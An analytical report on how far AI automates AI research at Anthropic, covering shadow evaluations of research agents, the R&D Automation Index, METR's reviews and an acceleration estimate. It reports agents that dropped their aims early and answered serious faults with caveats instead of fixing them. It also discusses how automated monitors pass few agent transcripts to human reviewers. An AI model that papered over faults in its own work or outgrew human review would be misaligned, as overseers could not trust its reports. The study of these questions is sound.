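Research often has no agreed metric to improve. Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, computing power for experiments, and web access. The papers weren't public yet, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would.

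The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored two and one out of six, both clear rejections. They proposed ideas close to the original authors' and then dismissed them based on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When other AI tools pointed out serious faults in the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures.

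The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Blind review would remove that bias but add noise. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The small number of runs is a bigger limitation. All three failed, but even if they were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 63%. The logs are better evidence than the number of failures, because they show similar errors of judgement in each run. However, the unspent budgets suggest that the agents might do better with software that kept them working, and stronger models have come out since.

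These experiments test an agent working alone, but an agent could speed up research without that ability. A company's researchers can choose the question, notice a dead end and tell the agent to start again, and they would still gain from having it do all the engineering. Anthropic similarly says that its own models match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but fall well short in choosing goals. An evaluator could add a condition to the shadow evaluation in which a researcher supervises the agent for an hour a day, and compare the time to a publishable result with the months the original authors needed.

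### Measuring work inside a laboratory

In September 2026, Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's research AI performs. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

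IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company listed about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

Errors by the rater could therefore change the result. Suppose Claude led 20% of the work, and the rater recognised 90% of those tasks but also counted 10% of the others as led by Claude. The index would then show 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. With the same rate of false attributions, the February figure would have been about 10% even if Claude had led nothing. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, the rise is more credible than the exact level. But the error rate may have grown since February,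 because more tasks now lie near the border between collaborating and leading.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. People outside the company could check Claude's ratings with fairly little effort by rating 200 randomly chosen tasks without seeing Claude's answers. They could then estimate the share of Claude-led work to within about six percentage points.

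They would need access to the records, which Anthropic controls. In January 2026, CSET complained in *When AI Builds AI* that the public depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Anthropic's interests could also distort the figure in either direction, because a high share makes its models look valuable to investors, while a low one makes it easier to argue that the company hasn't crossed a safety threshold. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to let outside evaluators verify such measurements, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

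Anthropic also published figures on checking, the other half of the scenario. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automatic monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. If the agents' work doubled and people still read 50 transcripts a week, that share would halve. Better monitors might compensate for this, but an evaluator would have to test that separately.

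### How AI can lead a quarter of the work without doubling progress

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes how much a whole process gains when only part of it speeds up. If AI makes a share f of the working time s times as fast, then

S = 1 ÷ [(1 − f) + f/s]

If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time, and nothing else changed, S would be only 1.35. The much larger share in which Claude collaborates therefore matters more. In the table, Claude does the work it leads ten times faster and leaves the last 10% of the work unchanged. All the speeds are invented.

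| Speed-up where Claude collaborates (64% of the work) | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3 |
| 1.2 times | 1.5 |
| 1.7 times | 2.0 |
| 3 times | 2.9 |

The same index value is thus compatible with anything from a modest gain to nearly a tripling, depending on how much time collaboration saves, which the index doesn't measure. The calculation also assumes that the percentages are shares of working time, which may be quite different from shares of tasks.

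Some delays don't come from labour. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments to run, even instant work by the researchers would at most double its speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more code.

AI may also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. If staff complete the same 74 tasks as before and Claude adds 26 that they would have skipped, Claude leads 26% of the tasks while the original work goes no faster. Some of the extra work may be valuable, such as an experiment that stops the team from pursuing a bad idea, but the share alone doesn't measure that value.

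### What METR accepted and disputed

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. Most of Anthropic's automated tests of this ability were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, assessed the argument claim by claim.

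| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict | METR's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at or very close to full automation of research | Agreed | The survey is weak evidence for it |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Uncertain | AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Agreed | The report's own evidence does not establish it |

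The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who thought the chance was 40% would all have chosen it, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

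Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five what they had meant but did not follow up with the people whose answers suggested low risk, which could bias the result toward low risk. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this as a "no". METR expected the company to correct the report.

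The survey's wording could also have influenced respondents. Its title mentioned the safety level that the survey was meant to help rule out, and the questions in its key table were about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR added that its own trials with software developers had made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere. Its own tests had shown the limits of Opus 4.6, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. The second kind of evidence is available only after a model has been out for some time, so it can't help a company decide whether to start using a new one.

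The objection about speed matters most for designing a test. METR described a laboratory in which AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people choose the direction. Such a laboratory has not fully automated research, but it might still progress much faster. The agents in the shadow evaluations roughly fit that description, since they could do the engineering but lacked judgement. A test for full automation would therefore miss the danger if the company's staff supplied the judgement. The review was not fully independent, since Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

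### The measurement of November 2026

METR then tried to measure the rate itself. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including results for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says they also held about fifteen interviews with staff and took no payment from the company. METR published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

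METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, gives the figure from Anthropic's capability index as 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

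The 95% interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate wider progress. Progress in the baseline period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look like a larger change. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these polls very little weight, partly because one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

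Anthropic's threshold counts only the acceleration due to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress sped up by a factor of 1.9 in total, the factor due to AI is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4 at the ends of the 95% interval. The central estimate is below a doubling, but the range includes one, and the 80% figure is also uncertain.

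Thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that, on her reading, Anthropic has already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. These figures neither establish that nor support a confident denial. The earlier rule for ruling out a capability would require the company to show that it is below the threshold, and it hasn't done so. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

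Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agrees with many of METR's conclusions and defends the redactions by saying the details could help other developers go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands relative to its policy. A second outside team with the same access could test METR's judgement without making the details public.

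A threshold defined as a sustained rate also takes time to confirm. If an index normally rises by 15 points a year and the pace doubles, the score is only 2.5 points above the old trend after two months, which a single unusually good model could explain. After six months the gap is 7.5 points, but by then the company has made a year's worth of progress at the old pace. A warning level of 1.5 would give the safety team more time, and according to thezvi, Anthropic's own estimate reached that level in September.
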